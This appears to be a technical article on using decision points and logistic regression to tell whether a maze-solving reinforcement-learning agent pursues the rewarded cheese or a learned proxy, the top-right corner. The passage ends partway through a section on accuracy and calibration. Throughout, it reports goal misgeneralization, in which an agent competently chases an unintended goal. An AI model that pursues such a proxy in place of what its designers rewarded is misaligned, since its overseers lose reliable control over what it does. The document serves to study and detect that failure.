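# Attributing an agent's choices to competing goals with statistics at decision points

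## The maze agent and its two candidate goals

If an AI agent learns by trial and error and the thing its designers reward is always in the same place, it can do well in training by seeking either the thing or the place. To tell which goal guides the agent, researchers can find situations where the two goals require different actions, record what the agent does there, and fit a statistical model that predicts its choice from measurable properties of the situation. In the best-documented application, the agent is a neural network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes. It learned in mazes where a piece of cheese was in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

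### Policy, reward and goal misgeneralization

The mouse is an agent in the sense used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. At each time step, the program observes a small colour picture of the whole maze and picks an action. Its policy is the function that gives the probability of each available action for any observation, usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. At a fork, the policy might put 0.75 on going up and 0.2 on going right, and spread the rest over the other actions. The program then draws an action at random with those probabilities, so it can take different turns on two runs through the same maze, and a single run shows only one draw at each step.

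Reaching the cheese yields a reward of 10 and ends the episode, which is one run through one maze. Nothing else yields a reward. The training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, adjusts the network's parameters so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more probable. It also discounts delayed reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so cheese a hundred steps away counts for about 9 instead of 10, which mildly encourages short routes. Reward shapes the parameters during training but is never an input to the policy, which only maps pictures to action probabilities.

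That leaves room for goal misgeneralization, in which an agent outside its training conditions keeps its competence but appears to pursue a goal other than the rewarded one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) set out to demonstrate this failure. It calls the rewarded goal the intended objective and the apparent one the behavioral objective. A mouse that runs an efficient route to an empty corner after the cheese has moved has kept its skill but misgeneralized its goal. If the mouse blundered into walls instead, the paper would count that as a failure of capability, because the mouse has lost its skill.

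Langosco and colleagues also define the distinction formally. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in a run. Its probability under a mixture of goal-directed agents is p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), where the sum runs over possible reward functions R and η(R) is the prior weight on each. Its probability under a mixture of "devices", which follow fixed rules without a goal, is p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. The test worked on a toy grid, with hand-written policies standing in for trained ones. Runs to the goal's former location had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture (lower means more probable). For a policy that got lost, the figures were 72 and 69.

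In principle, the same method gives a probability for each goal the agent might have. But Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and that a useful prior over goals is hard to write down. Counting choices at forks addresses the same question with far less computation, but researchers must first narrow the possible goals to two by hand.

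### The network and its training

The mazes come from Procgen, a suite of video games that generate their own levels. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze that can be as large as 25 by 25 squares. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the main study of the mouse's choices, uses a network that Langosco and colleagues had already trained. The network is convolutional, meaning that it processes an image by sliding small filters across it. It has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. It takes in a picture of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses among five actions: up, right, down, left and doing nothing. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 mazes.

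The network has no recurrent component and receives no earlier frames, so the same picture always produces the same probabilities, however the mouse got there. This simplifies the statistics, because whatever influences the choice at a fork must be in the picture, and the mouse's history doesn't need to be reconstructed.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the corner square. That agent ignored cheese placed elsewhere and ran to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a square region in the corner and varied the region's size. Mini and colleagues count fifteen such networks, one for each size from 1×1 to 15×15 (the original paper gives sizes up to 16). Agents trained with larger regions were better at reaching cheese in arbitrary places, but they still used location as a proxy for cheese unless the region was quite large.

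Mini and colleagues mainly studied the 5×5 network. In the 1×1 case, cheese and corner coincide in every training maze, so the reward cannot favour one goal over the other. In the 5×5 case, however, a mouse that ran to the corner square and stayed there would often miss the cheese, so training must have rewarded some steering by the cheese itself, though only near the corner. Consistent with this, the 1×1 and 2×2 networks never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region.

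### One network, several destinations

In testing, the cheese can be anywhere in the maze. Mini and colleagues show four test mazes in which the same network, with the same parameters, takes the mouse to the cheese in two and past the cheese to the corner in the other two. In mazes where the two goals conflict, the mouse gets the cheese roughly 70 per cent of the time.

The mouse's distance from the cheese does not by itself predict whether it will go for the cheese. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an earlier and more informal report on the same network, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) describe a maze where the mouse comes within three squares of the cheese and still leaves for the corner. In another maze it makes a four-square detour to get the cheese, and in a third it will not go two squares out of its way. They reject the explanation that training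 stopped too early.

In some mazes the mouse reaches neither the cheese nor the top-right corner. Turner and colleagues first dismissed these cases as exceptions, but later decided that was a mistake and that the agent's goals are richer than "get the cheese" plus "go to the top right". The two-goal framing is therefore a simplification. This matters when recording outcomes, because if the only measure is whether the mouse reached the cheese, a mouse that stalls halfway is counted the same as one that ran to the corner.

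The candidate goals come from the researchers, and other descriptions may fit the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues met this problem in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent had always found a coin against a wall at the right-hand end of the level. "Move right" and "move to the wall" both fit what it had learned. To separate the two, they built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and walked through it every time, which fits "move right" and rules out stopping at the wall. In the cheese mazes, situations where the candidate goals lead to different actions occur without anyone building them.

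### The decision square

In a small example maze, seven squares by seven, the mouse starts at the bottom left. A corridor runs up the left edge and then along the top edge to the top-right corner. At the fourth square from the bottom, a side passage opens to the right and runs for three squares to a dead end, where the cheese lies. The mouse's first three moves are up whether its goal is the cheese or the corner. The fourth square is the decision square, where the paths to the two goals separate and the mouse must either turn right toward the cheese or continue up toward the corner.

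A maze has at most one decision point. The generator builds mazes without loops, so exactly one direct route connects any two squares. The routes from the start to the cheese and to the corner share an opening stretch, and once they separate they cannot meet again.

If the cheese is halfway along the top edge instead of in the side passage, a mouse heading for the corner runs straight over it, collects the reward, and the episode ends. A mouse heading for the cheese does the same. There is no decision square, so the result doesn't help distinguish the two goals. An outcome multiplies the odds of the cheese goal against the corner goal by the ratio P(outcome | cheese goal) / P(outcome | corner goal). Here both probabilities are close to 1, so the ratio is too. At the fork in the first maze, by contrast, a cheese-seeker might turn right nine times in ten and a corner-seeker one time in ten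 (invented numbers). A single right turn would then multiply the odds by nine.

Mini and colleagues therefore excluded mazes without a decision square before fitting anything. Langosco and colleagues had applied the same reasoning in a related experiment, in which they trained the agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding runs in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

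Reaching an object is weaker evidence of a goal than it seems, because an agent can reach one by chance. A follow-up to the gem experiment, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), used a simplified 5×5 maze without dead ends, where even an agent moving at random usually reached one of the objects before time ran out. This should happen less often in larger mazes with dead ends, but the possibility is a reason to look at the probabilities at the fork as well as where the mouse finishes.

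### Two tools

Mini and colleagues approached the puzzle in two ways, one of which was a statistical analysis of the mouse's choices. For about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, they measured distances between landmarks, noted whether the mouse got the cheese, and fitted a model that predicts the outcome from the distances. The model describes the sort of maze in which the mouse goes to the cheese. If it predicts better than a constant guess, the odds of the mouse getting the cheese depend on the maze. Even a good prediction doesn't reveal what the network computes, because mazes with distant cheese differ from mazes with near cheese in many respects, and the network may respond to any of them.

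The other tool was to edit activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes between the input picture and the action probabilities. The researchers overwrite or shift some of these numbers while the network runs, without changing its parameters, and see whether the mouse behaves differently. For instance, subtracting the difference that the cheese makes to the activations causes the mouse to ignore the cheese in most mazes. These edits are used to study how the choice comes about and whether a given internal quantity influences it. Unlike the regression, such an edit is an experiment, but it doesn't measure how often each goal prevails across ordinary mazes, or under what conditions.

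### Work with the maze since 2023

Turner and colleagues published their report in March 2023, and Mini and colleagues published their paper that October. Much of the work since then has involved training new agents in similar mazes, often to prevent the failure. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), for example, kept the cheese maze, with training regions of size 1 to 10, and tried a reward model built from a language model's preferences.

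Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) make the most thorough attempt at prevention in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. One of their environments, "Cheese in the Corner", is a new implementation in which the favoured corner is the top left. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for reaching the corner is also optimal for reaching the cheese, and distinguishing otherwise. Non-distinguishing levels include those with the cheese in the corner or on the way there. This distinction is similar to the decision square, but is applied to training instead of measurement.

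Their theory explains why a few distinguishing levels may not help. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of training levels is distinguishing, a policy that always runs to the corner loses at most α on average. If training only gets within ε of the best possible return, that policy can be good enough when α is no larger than ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that standard training in the cheese maze misgeneralized until about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. The share required seems to vary a good deal between environments, since in CoinRun Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of levels.

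The proposed remedy is to train against an adversary that picks levels with high regret, the gap between the best achievable return and what the current policy gets. For a mouse that ignores the cheese, regret is high when the cheese lies off its route. In the cheese maze, all the regret-based methods worked when 1 per cent of training levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. In a harder game with keys and chests, however, one of them did worse than standard training because its estimates of regret were poor. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 versions of one wall layout, each with the cheese in a different place, and mapped where the mouse succeeded. The area where it succeeded grew with α and was larger for the more advanced methods.

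Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, take a more statistical approach. They trained over a hundred agents to seek objects of a given colour and shape, then put each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. They recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps. They gave each object a score and modelled the probability of preferring A to B as σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. Scores fitted on three quarters of the data predicted the more frequent choice in the held-out pairs about 90 per cent of the time. This is also a model of choice between goals, but it takes the objects as inputs and averages over the distances in individual mazes. The objects never change for the 2023 mouse, so a model of its choices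 has to use the distances.

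## Turning episodes into a table of decisions

The statistical model uses a table with one row per maze. Each measured property of the maze has its own column, and the last column records whether the mouse reached the cheese. Mini and colleagues drew 10,000 seeds at random, without repeats, from the numbers between 0 and one million. A seed is the number from which the generator builds a maze, so the same seed always gives the same maze. They ran the mouse once through each maze and kept 5,239 of the 10,000 rows.

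The paper describes this sampling for all fifteen networks, but the regressions that compare the networks use only about 550 mazes each. If about half the mazes pass the filters, as they did for the main network, those 550 would come from roughly a thousand seeds per network.

### One run per maze

Repeat runs through a maze differ only in the actions the program samples. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, by Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, states that transitions are deterministic in every Procgen game, meaning a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state.

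A single run records only whether the mouse reached the cheese. If the mouse would reach it in 60 of 100 runs through some maze, the table still shows just a 1 or a 0 for that maze, and another maze with the same odds may get the opposite entry. This noise averages out over thousands of mazes. A run through a new maze is usually more useful than another run through an old one for estimating how the odds vary with distance, because it adds a new set of distances.

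With only one run per maze, the table can't show whether two mazes with similar distances had different outcomes by chance or because of some property that no column measures. Running the agent twenty times in each of a few hundred mazes would help. If success rates differed between similar mazes by more than chance would explain, the table would be missing a column.

### The two filters

The first filter drops every maze without a decision square. Mini and colleagues describe a second filter, which drops mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 region. They wanted to know how the mouse behaves when the cheese is somewhere unfamiliar. Cheese in that region is also probably only a few steps from the decision square.

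However, the team's earlier account of the same analysis also reports 5,239 runs left out of 10,000, but mentions only the first filter. Both accounts could be right only if the second filter removed nothing, which is hard to believe because many mazes have both a fork and cheese near the corner.

The difference matters because the mouse learned in training to reach cheese in that region almost every time. Keeping these mazes adds rows in which the cheese is close to the corner and the outcome is nearly always 1. Distance from the corner then looks more influential than it is when the cheese is in an unfamiliar position.

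The mouse's overall success rate weakly suggests that the second filter may not have been applied. For the informal report of March 2023, Mini and colleagues used an earlier batch of 8,000 mazes for fitting and 2,000 for checking. They mention no filter on the cheese's position and give a success rate of 69.1 per cent. In the later table of 5,239, the rate is 71.4 per cent. The second filter should have lowered the rate by removing near-certain successes, but the rate rose. The two batches could differ in other ways, though, and chance might account for much of the 2.3-point gap. The team has published its code and data, so anyone can check whether the filter was applied.

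Both filters remove a larger share of small mazes than of large ones. The route from the start to the corner takes up more of the open squares in a small maze, so the cheese often lies on it. The second filter would remove every maze of 5×5 or smaller, because the whole maze is inside the region. The region covers 25 of 49 squares in a 7×7 maze, but only 25 of 625 in a 25×25 maze. The second filter would also remove the 7×7 example maze with the cheese at the end of a side passage, even though it has a good decision square, because the cheese is in the fourth column and fourth row, just inside the region.

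### Eleven features

The features began as impressions from watching videos of the mouse. In the March report, Mini and colleagues name three distances that seemed to matter: from the decision square to the cheese, from the decision square to the top right, and from the cheese to the top right.

"Close" can mean few steps along the corridors or a short straight line across the picture, and "top right" can mean the corner square itself or the 5×5 region where the cheese lay in training. To cover every combination, the team measured both kinds of distance for each of five pairs of landmarks, then added one more feature.

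| Landmarks | Measures | Impression behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Decision square and cheese | Path, Euclidean | The mouse favours cheese that is near when it has to choose |
| Decision square and corner square | Path, Euclidean | A fork near the corner resembles the situations in which going for cheese paid off in training |
| Decision square and 5×5 region | Path, Euclidean | The same, with "top right" taken as the whole training region |
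| Cheese and corner square | Path, Euclidean | Cheese near the corner resembles the cheese in training |
| Cheese and 5×5 region | Path, Euclidean | The same, with "top right" taken as the whole training region |
| Cheese alone | Norm of its coordinates | Cheese far up and to the right in the picture resembles the cheese in training |

Path distance and Euclidean distance can differ greatly. In the seven-by-seven example, the cheese is 3 squares from the decision square by either measure. But the mouse would have to walk 12 steps to get from the cheese to the corner, back through the side passage and around two edges of the maze, while the straight-line distance is about 4.2 squares.

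There was a theoretical reason to measure both distances. If an agent simply maximizes discounted reward, its choices should depend on how many steps away the cheese is and not on the straight-line distance, because the path around the walls determines when the reward arrives. If Euclidean distance still mattered among mazes with equal path distances, the mouse would be responding to something like visual closeness. Turner had proposed testing for this before the project began. He expected the effect because of shard theory, the view that training builds several drives that different contexts activate to different degrees. There were therefore stronger grounds for including the Euclidean distance from the decision square to the cheese than for including a feature that someone picked out after watching the mouse. The team drew new mazes at random, which gives some protection for the features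 that did come from the videos.

The eleventh feature is the norm of the cheese's coordinates, meaning its straight-line distance from the bottom-left corner of the 25×25 grid. The norm was a stand-in for the cheese's closeness to the maze's top-right corner. To compute that closeness directly, the network would have to locate the corner, which varies from maze to maze, whereas the norm depends only on the cheese's position on the fixed grid. Mini and colleagues found a correlation of −0.550 between the norm and the cheese's Euclidean distance from the top-right square. The match is loose because walls pad out small mazes to fill the grid, so the same grid position can be beside the corner of a small maze and far from the corner of a large one.

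One column is always the sum of two others, so the three together hold only two columns' worth of information. Because the maze has no loops, the only direct route from the cheese to the corner passes through the decision square. The path distance from the cheese to the corner therefore equals the path distance from the decision square to the cheese plus the path distance from the decision square to the corner. In the example, 12 = 3 + 9.

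Six of the eleven features, all of them distances from the cheese, individually predict the outcome better than a constant guess.

### What counts as choosing the cheese

The last column records whether the mouse reached the cheese, and about 1,500 of the 5,239 rows have a 0 there. Those rows include mice that reached neither goal, so the regression strictly distinguishes reaching the cheese from every other outcome, although Mini and colleagues describe it as predicting whether the policy misgeneralizes.

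Grouping episodes that reach neither goal with those that reach the corner can distort the effect of a feature. In an invented example, the mouse runs 100 mazes with the cheese nearby and 100 with it far away. In the near group it reaches the cheese 80 times, the corner 15 times and neither 5 times. In the far group the counts are 60, 15 and 25. The odds of cheese against everything else drop from 4 to 1.5, but the odds of cheese against corner drop only from 5.3 to 4. Most of the first drop comes from episodes in which the mouse got stuck or stopped somewhere else, so it would be a mistake to read it all as a loss of interest in the cheese.

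A three-way outcome would separate the two effects. The usual model for it has two equations instead of one:

log [P(cheese) / P(corner)] = a₁ + b₁x

log [P(neither) / P(corner)] = a₂ + b₂x

Here x is a feature such as path distance, and b₁ and b₂ measure its influence. The first equation covers the conflict between the two goals. The second shows where the two-goal description fails, which would be useful in itself because the team concluded that the mouse has more than two goals.

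Langosco and colleagues similarly distinguished CoinRun runs in which the agent died or got stuck from runs in which it reached the end of the level without getting the coin. But they measured how often the first kind occurred in training levels and how often the second occurred in test levels, so they didn't sort a single set of runs three ways.

The table also needs a rule for what counts as reaching the corner. Reaching the cheese ends the episode but reaching the corner doesn't, so a mouse that runs to the corner, wanders back and finds the cheese is recorded as a 1. Many runs also stop short of the corner square. One workable rule would be to record whichever the mouse enters first, the cheese square or the top-right region, though that would misclassify a mouse whose route to the cheese crosses the region.

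An agent can also get a 1 by accident. To allow for this in CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it anyway. Their agent missed the coin less often than this blind agent would have, even when every training level had the coin at the end. A similar test for the mouse would remove the cheese from the picture and count how often the mouse crosses the square where the cheese had been. It could cross that square fairly often in mazes where the cheese is one step off the route to the corner.

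### The effect of path length

Recording only the end of the run also makes the results depend on distance for reasons unrelated to preference. Suppose the mouse has settled on the cheese, wants it equally at any distance, and keeps to the route with probability 0.99 at each step. It completes a route of n steps with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 90 per cent for 10 steps and 67 per cent for 40.

In the regression, this looks the same as a preference for near cheese. When the success rate falls from 90 to 67 per cent, the odds of success fall from about 9.5 to 2. Their logarithm, the log-odds that the regression models, falls by 1.5 over 30 steps. The regression would therefore give path distance a coefficient of about -0.05 per step, although the mouse is indifferent to distance.

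The 0.99 must be the probability, at each step, that the mouse doesn't leave the route permanently. A mouse that enters a side passage can come back out, so the true value may be much closer to 1. At 0.999 per step, the mouse completes 99 per cent of 10-step routes and 96 per cent of 40-step routes. If it always turns toward the cheese, the log-odds still drop by about 1.4, because failures are still roughly four times as common on the long routes. But if it turns toward the cheese only 70 per cent of the time, most failures happen at the fork, and the drop is only about 0.1, compared with about 0.7 at 0.99 per step. We can't tell from the last column of the table which per-step probability is closer to the truth.

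It helps to split success into its stages. If the mouse never doubles back,

P(cheese) = P(reaches the decision square) × P(turns toward the cheese there) × P(completes the branch).

Only the middle factor represents the choice between the goals. If the fork is 20 steps from the start and the cheese is 20 steps beyond the fork, a mouse that gets each step right with probability 0.99 and always turns toward the cheese reaches the cheese only 67 per cent of the time. None of the eleven features measures the path from the start to the fork.

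### Measuring the first move instead

The researchers can read the middle factor directly from the network. They place the mouse on the decision square, run the network once, and take the probability of the action that leads toward the cheese. (The network has 15 outputs because all the Procgen games share one set of controls, so they first add up the probabilities of outputs that produce the same one of the five actions.) This gives a number between 0 and 1 for each maze instead of a yes or no. Random sampling of actions doesn't affect this number, and the length of the branch can affect it only if the network responds to that length.

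Mini and colleagues used this measure for mazes that they edited by hand, partly because the agent could reach the cheese less often at longer path distances merely because more moves have to go right. They also used it in 100 mazes to measure the effects of their activation edits. They didn't use it for the main regression, where gathering the numbers would have taken substantial extra work, though they suspected that it would show the influence of Euclidean distance more clearly. It would also let them compare the two goals directly, through the ratio of the probability of the cheese move to that of the corner move.

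The first move can also mislead, because the network produces new probabilities at the next square and a mouse that turned toward the cheese may turn back. The probabilities at the fork measure the pull of each goal only at that square, so we still need the end of the run to see whether the mouse reaches the goal it first turned toward.

Mini and colleagues have another measure that takes in the whole route. For the path from the start to a given square, they multiply the probabilities of the n correct actions and take the nth root:

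P_path = (π(a₀ | s₀) × … × π(aₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁))^(1/n)

A mouse with a probability of 0.99 at every step scores 0.99 whether the route has 10 steps or 40, so path length doesn't affect the score. They use the score to map how readily the mouse can be steered to different parts of a maze. But it would be a poor measure of the choice at a fork, because it gives the fork no more weight than any other step. On a 40-step route with 0.99 at all the other steps, raising the probability of the move toward the cheese at the fork from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the score only from 0.93 to 0.99.

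### Maze size as a hidden variable

Cheese can be near the corner in a maze of any size, but it can be far away only in a large maze. The maximum straight-line distance is about 8.5 squares in a 7×7 maze and about 34 in a 25×25 maze, and a distance of 20 squares requires a maze at least 16 squares wide. The cheese-to-corner distance therefore partly reflects maze size, which none of the eleven features records directly.

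Maze size could affect the outcome in several ways. A large maze has a longer approach to the fork and more side passages on the way, so the mouse has more chances to go astray. The picture also looks different, because padding fills most of it when the maze is small. If the mouse got lost more often in large mazes, the table would show less success with cheese far from the corner, even if the cheese's position relative to the corner had no effect on the mouse's choices. There is some evidence that size affects this network, since Mini and colleagues found that steering the mouse to a chosen square works less well in larger mazes.

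The simplest remedy is to add a column for maze size. This works only if distances vary enough among mazes of the same size. Large mazes are the useful ones here, because the cheese in a 25×25 maze can be almost anywhere from beside the corner to 34 squares away. The regression could also be run separately for each size, much as Mini and colleagues compare results on 13×13 mazes alone in one part of their work on activation edits. Each estimate would then use fewer rows, and some cheese positions already have few mazes. When the team grouped 10,000 mazes with decision squares by the cheese's offset from the corner, in patches of five squares by five, the emptiest patch held 35 mazes.

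## Fitting and reading a model of the choice

The regression follows from a simple picture of the decision square. The cheese and the corner each pull on the mouse, and the mouse goes wherever the pull is stronger. Its actions are partly random, so each pull needs a random part as well as a part that depends on the maze:

U(cheese) = V(cheese) + ε₁

U(corner) = V(corner) + ε₂

V is the part of U that the measured features account for, and ε is the rest. The mouse goes to the cheese when U(cheese) is larger than U(corner).

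Economists use the same model for people choosing one of several options, such as an occupation or a way of getting to the shops, and call it a random utility model. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) traces it to the psychologist Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that a person comparing stimuli draws a scale of values at random and picks the one that scores highest.

To get from pulls to probabilities, the model needs a distribution for ε. Thurstone used the normal distribution, which leads to probit regression. If instead the two random parts are independent and each falls below y with probability exp(−e^(−y)), the result is the logistic formula:

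P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[V(cheese) − V(corner)]))

Rearranged, this becomes

log [P(cheese) / P(corner)] = V(cheese) − V(corner)

The log-odds that the mouse chooses the cheese are the pull of the cheese minus the pull of the corner. Probit and logistic curves have nearly the same shape, so choosing the logistic one adds little to what we assume about the mouse. The logistic curve also resembles how the network gets action probabilities at a single step, by exponentiating its outputs and dividing each result by their sum.

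The random part, ε, can have two different sources. McFadden points out that a person who draws new tastes for every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but differing tastes, from which the experimenter samples at random. For the mouse, ε could come from the random sampling of actions or from properties of the mazes that aren't recorded in the data. With only one run per maze, the model fits equally well in both cases.

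The formula also has a known weakness when there are more than two options. In McFadden's example, people are indifferent between a pony and a bicycle, and are then offered a second bicycle in another colour. The pony should keep about half the choices, but the formula gives each option a third. Stopping just short of the corner and reaching it are rather like the two bicycles. The weakness can't affect a regression with two outcomes, but it could mislead researchers who fitted three outcomes and then predicted behaviour in mazes where one destination is missing.

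### The signs to expect

Suppose each pull weakens steadily with distance from the decision square:

V(cheese) = a₁ − b₁ × (distance to cheese)

V(corner) = a₂ − b₂ × (distance to corner)

where b₁ and b₂ are positive. Subtracting gives

log-odds of cheese = (a₁ − a₂) − b₁ × (distance to cheese) + b₂ × (distance to corner)

The coefficient on the distance to the cheese should be negative, because a mouse is less likely to choose the cheese when it is far away. The coefficient on the distance to the corner should be positive, because a mouse is less likely to choose a distant corner over the cheese. Suppose, with invented values, that a₁ − a₂ is 1 and the two coefficients are −0.1 and 0.1. A mouse 5 steps from the cheese and 20 from the corner then goes to the cheese 92 per cent of the time. If the corner is also only 5 steps away, that drops to 73 per cent.

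This model doesn't include the distance between the cheese and the corner. That distance would matter only if the cheese's position changed the strength of its pull, for instance because the network responds more to cheese placed near where it was during training. A regression can include a term for this, but the model would then assume more than two fixed attractions that fade with distance.

### One feature at a time

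Mini and colleagues first fitted a separate regression for each of their eleven features. They fitted each model to a random 80 per cent of the mazes, tested it on the rest, and repeated this over many random splits. A probability above one half counted as a prediction that the mouse would reach the cheese, and accuracy was the share of test mazes the model predicted correctly. Always predicting cheese gave a baseline accuracy of 71.4 per cent.

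| Feature used alone | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cheese to 5×5 region, Euclidean | 77.5% |
| Cheese to corner square, Euclidean | 77.3% |
| Decision square to cheese, Euclidean | 76.1% |
| Decision square to cheese, path | 75.4% |
| Cheese to 5×5 region, path | 73.5% |
| Cheese to corner square, path | 73.2% |
| Norm of the cheese's coordinates | 71.3% |
| Decision square to corner square, Euclidean | 71.2% |
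| Decision square to corner square, path | 70.9% |
| Decision square to 5×5 region, path | 70.8% |
| Decision square to 5×5 region, Euclidean | 70.8% |

The six features that beat the baseline all have negative coefficients, so the mouse is less likely to get the cheese when these distances are greater. For each pair of landmarks these features cover, Euclidean distance predicts the outcome better than path distance. That would fit a mouse that responds to visual closeness, but for the distance from the decision square to the cheese, the margin is only 0.7 percentage points, or about 37 of 5,239 mazes.

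None of the four distances from the decision square to the corner or its region beats the baseline, although they have a role in the two-attraction model. A fitted model can do worse than a constant guess when its feature is only weakly related to the outcome. It then predicts cheese in almost every maze, as the baseline does, so their accuracy differs only because of the few mazes where the model predicts the corner. A few chance errors there can put the model below the baseline's 71.4 per cent.

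### Three features together

For their main result, Mini and colleagues kept three features whose coefficients had held their signs across a range of regressions. The fitted model is

log-odds of cheese = 1.355 − 1.405 x₁ − 0.577 x₂ − 0.516 x₃

Here x₁ is the Euclidean distance from the cheese to the corner square, x₂ is the path distance from the decision square to the cheese, and x₃ is the Euclidean distance from the decision square to the cheese. The model's accuracy averaged 82.4 per cent over ten random splits. In a table of 5,239 mazes, always predicting cheese would be wrong about 1,500 times, and a model with this accuracy about 920 times.

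Mini and colleagues conclude from this improvement over the baseline that the policy pursues "context-dependent" goals. However, some of the variation between mazes could come from how reliably the mouse completes a route.

The two-attraction model predicts the negative coefficients on x₂ and x₃, but the largest coefficient is on x₁, which that model doesn't include. The fitted model also has no term for the distance from the decision square to the corner, so it in effect gives the corner the same pull in every maze. It therefore can't test the prediction that a more distant corner makes the agent more likely to choose the cheese.

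### What one unit means

We need to know the units of the distances to read the coefficients as effects. Mini and colleagues don't state whether they standardised the features, that is, subtracted each feature's average and divided by its standard deviation. If they didn't, −0.577 is the change in log-odds for one extra step to the cheese. If they did, it is the change for one extra standard deviation, which might be ten steps or more.

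The published numbers show that the model's inputs were not raw distances. In any maze with a decision square, all three distances are at least 1, so with raw distances the log-odds would be at most 1.355 − 1.405 − 0.577 − 0.516 = −1.143, a probability of 24 per cent. Yet the mouse reaches the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the mazes. For the 7×7 example maze, where x₁ is about 4.2 and the other two distances are 3, the formula would give a 0.04 per cent probability of reaching the cheese, although the cheese is inside the region where the mouse learned to find it.

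Standardised features, however, fit the published numbers well. A logistic regression with an intercept gives predicted probabilities that average very close to the observed rate. With standardised features, the log-odds have a mean of 1.355 and a standard deviation of about 1.8, allowing for the correlation between the two distances from the decision square to the cheese. If the log-odds are roughly normally distributed, the predicted probabilities average about 71 per cent, almost exactly the observed rate. Standardisation is by far the most likely interpretation, although this calculation is rough and the team's published code would show whether the features were standardised.

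Applying the formula to a particular maze also requires the averages and standard deviations, which the published model doesn't include, so the ones below are invented.

| Feature | Average | Standard deviation | This maze | Standardised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, Euclidean | 12 | 6 | 18 | +1 |
| Decision square to cheese, path | 14 | 12 | 8 | −0.5 |
| Decision square to cheese, Euclidean | 6.5 | 5 | 4 | −0.5 |

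The log-odds are 1.355 − 1.405 × 1 + 0.577 × 0.5 + 0.516 × 0.5, or about 0.50, so the probability of cheese is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.50)), or about 62 per cent. Moving the cheese to the average distance from the corner, without changing its distance from the decision square, would raise this to 87 per cent. Moving it to 24 squares from the corner would lower it to 29 per cent.

Exponentiating a coefficient gives the factor by which the odds change. An extra standard deviation of path distance multiplies the odds of cheese by e^(−0.577), or 0.56, and an extra standard deviation of distance between cheese and corner multiplies them by about 0.25. The change in probability depends on the starting probability. Multiplying the odds by 0.56 lowers a probability of 50 per cent to 36 per cent, but lowers a probability of 97 per cent only to 95 per cent.

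A feature that varies widely across the sampled mazes gets a larger standardised coefficient than one that has the same effect per unit but varies little, so these coefficients don't directly measure how much the mouse cares about each square. A sample with more small mazes would change both coefficients. Dividing −0.577 by the invented spread of 12 steps gives about −0.05 per step. This happens to match the effect worked out earlier for a mouse that is indifferent to distance but leaves its route for good with probability 0.01 at each step. We would need the true spread to judge how much of the coefficient such lapses might explain. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the sizes of the coefficients and base their case on the signs and their stability.

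### The L1 penalty

Ordinary logistic regression chooses the intercept and coefficients that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the log loss, which for each maze is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Mini and colleagues used a version with an L1 penalty, which minimises

total log loss + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … )

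The b's are the coefficients, and λ is a number the researcher sets. Each coefficient adds a penalty proportional to its size, so the fit makes a coefficient larger only when the improvement in prediction outweighs the added penalty. All the coefficients tend to be somewhat closer to zero than they would be without the penalty.

Some coefficients become exactly zero because the penalty grows by λ per unit as soon as a coefficient moves away from zero. If a small move reduces the log loss by less than λ per unit, the best value is zero. A penalty on the square of the coefficient is negligible near zero, so it shrinks coefficients but almost never makes them exactly zero.

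The penalty is another reason to standardise. If a distance were measured in tens of squares instead of single squares, its coefficient would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect, and the penalty on it would be ten times as heavy. Standardising removes this dependence on the choice of unit.

The team also fitted the three-feature model to the other networks. Across thirteen networks, trained with cheese regions from 3×3 to 15×15, the coefficients on x₁ and x₂ were always negative. The coefficient on x₃, the Euclidean distance from the decision square to the cheese, was exactly 0 for three networks, positive for one and negative for nine.

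Straight-line distance may still influence the three networks whose coefficient for it is zero. A zero means only that, with path distance already in the model and data from about 550 mazes, adding straight-line distance didn't improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. With more mazes or a smaller λ, the same network could have a nonzero coefficient. A penalized fit is therefore better for finding a short list of useful predictors than for showing that a feature has no influence.

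### Accuracy, log loss and calibration

Accuracy reflects only which side of 50 per cent a predicted probability falls on, so a 51 per cent chance of the mouse choosing the cheese and a 99 per cent chance both count as predictions of cheese. A feature can therefore strongly influence the mouse without changing the accuracy.

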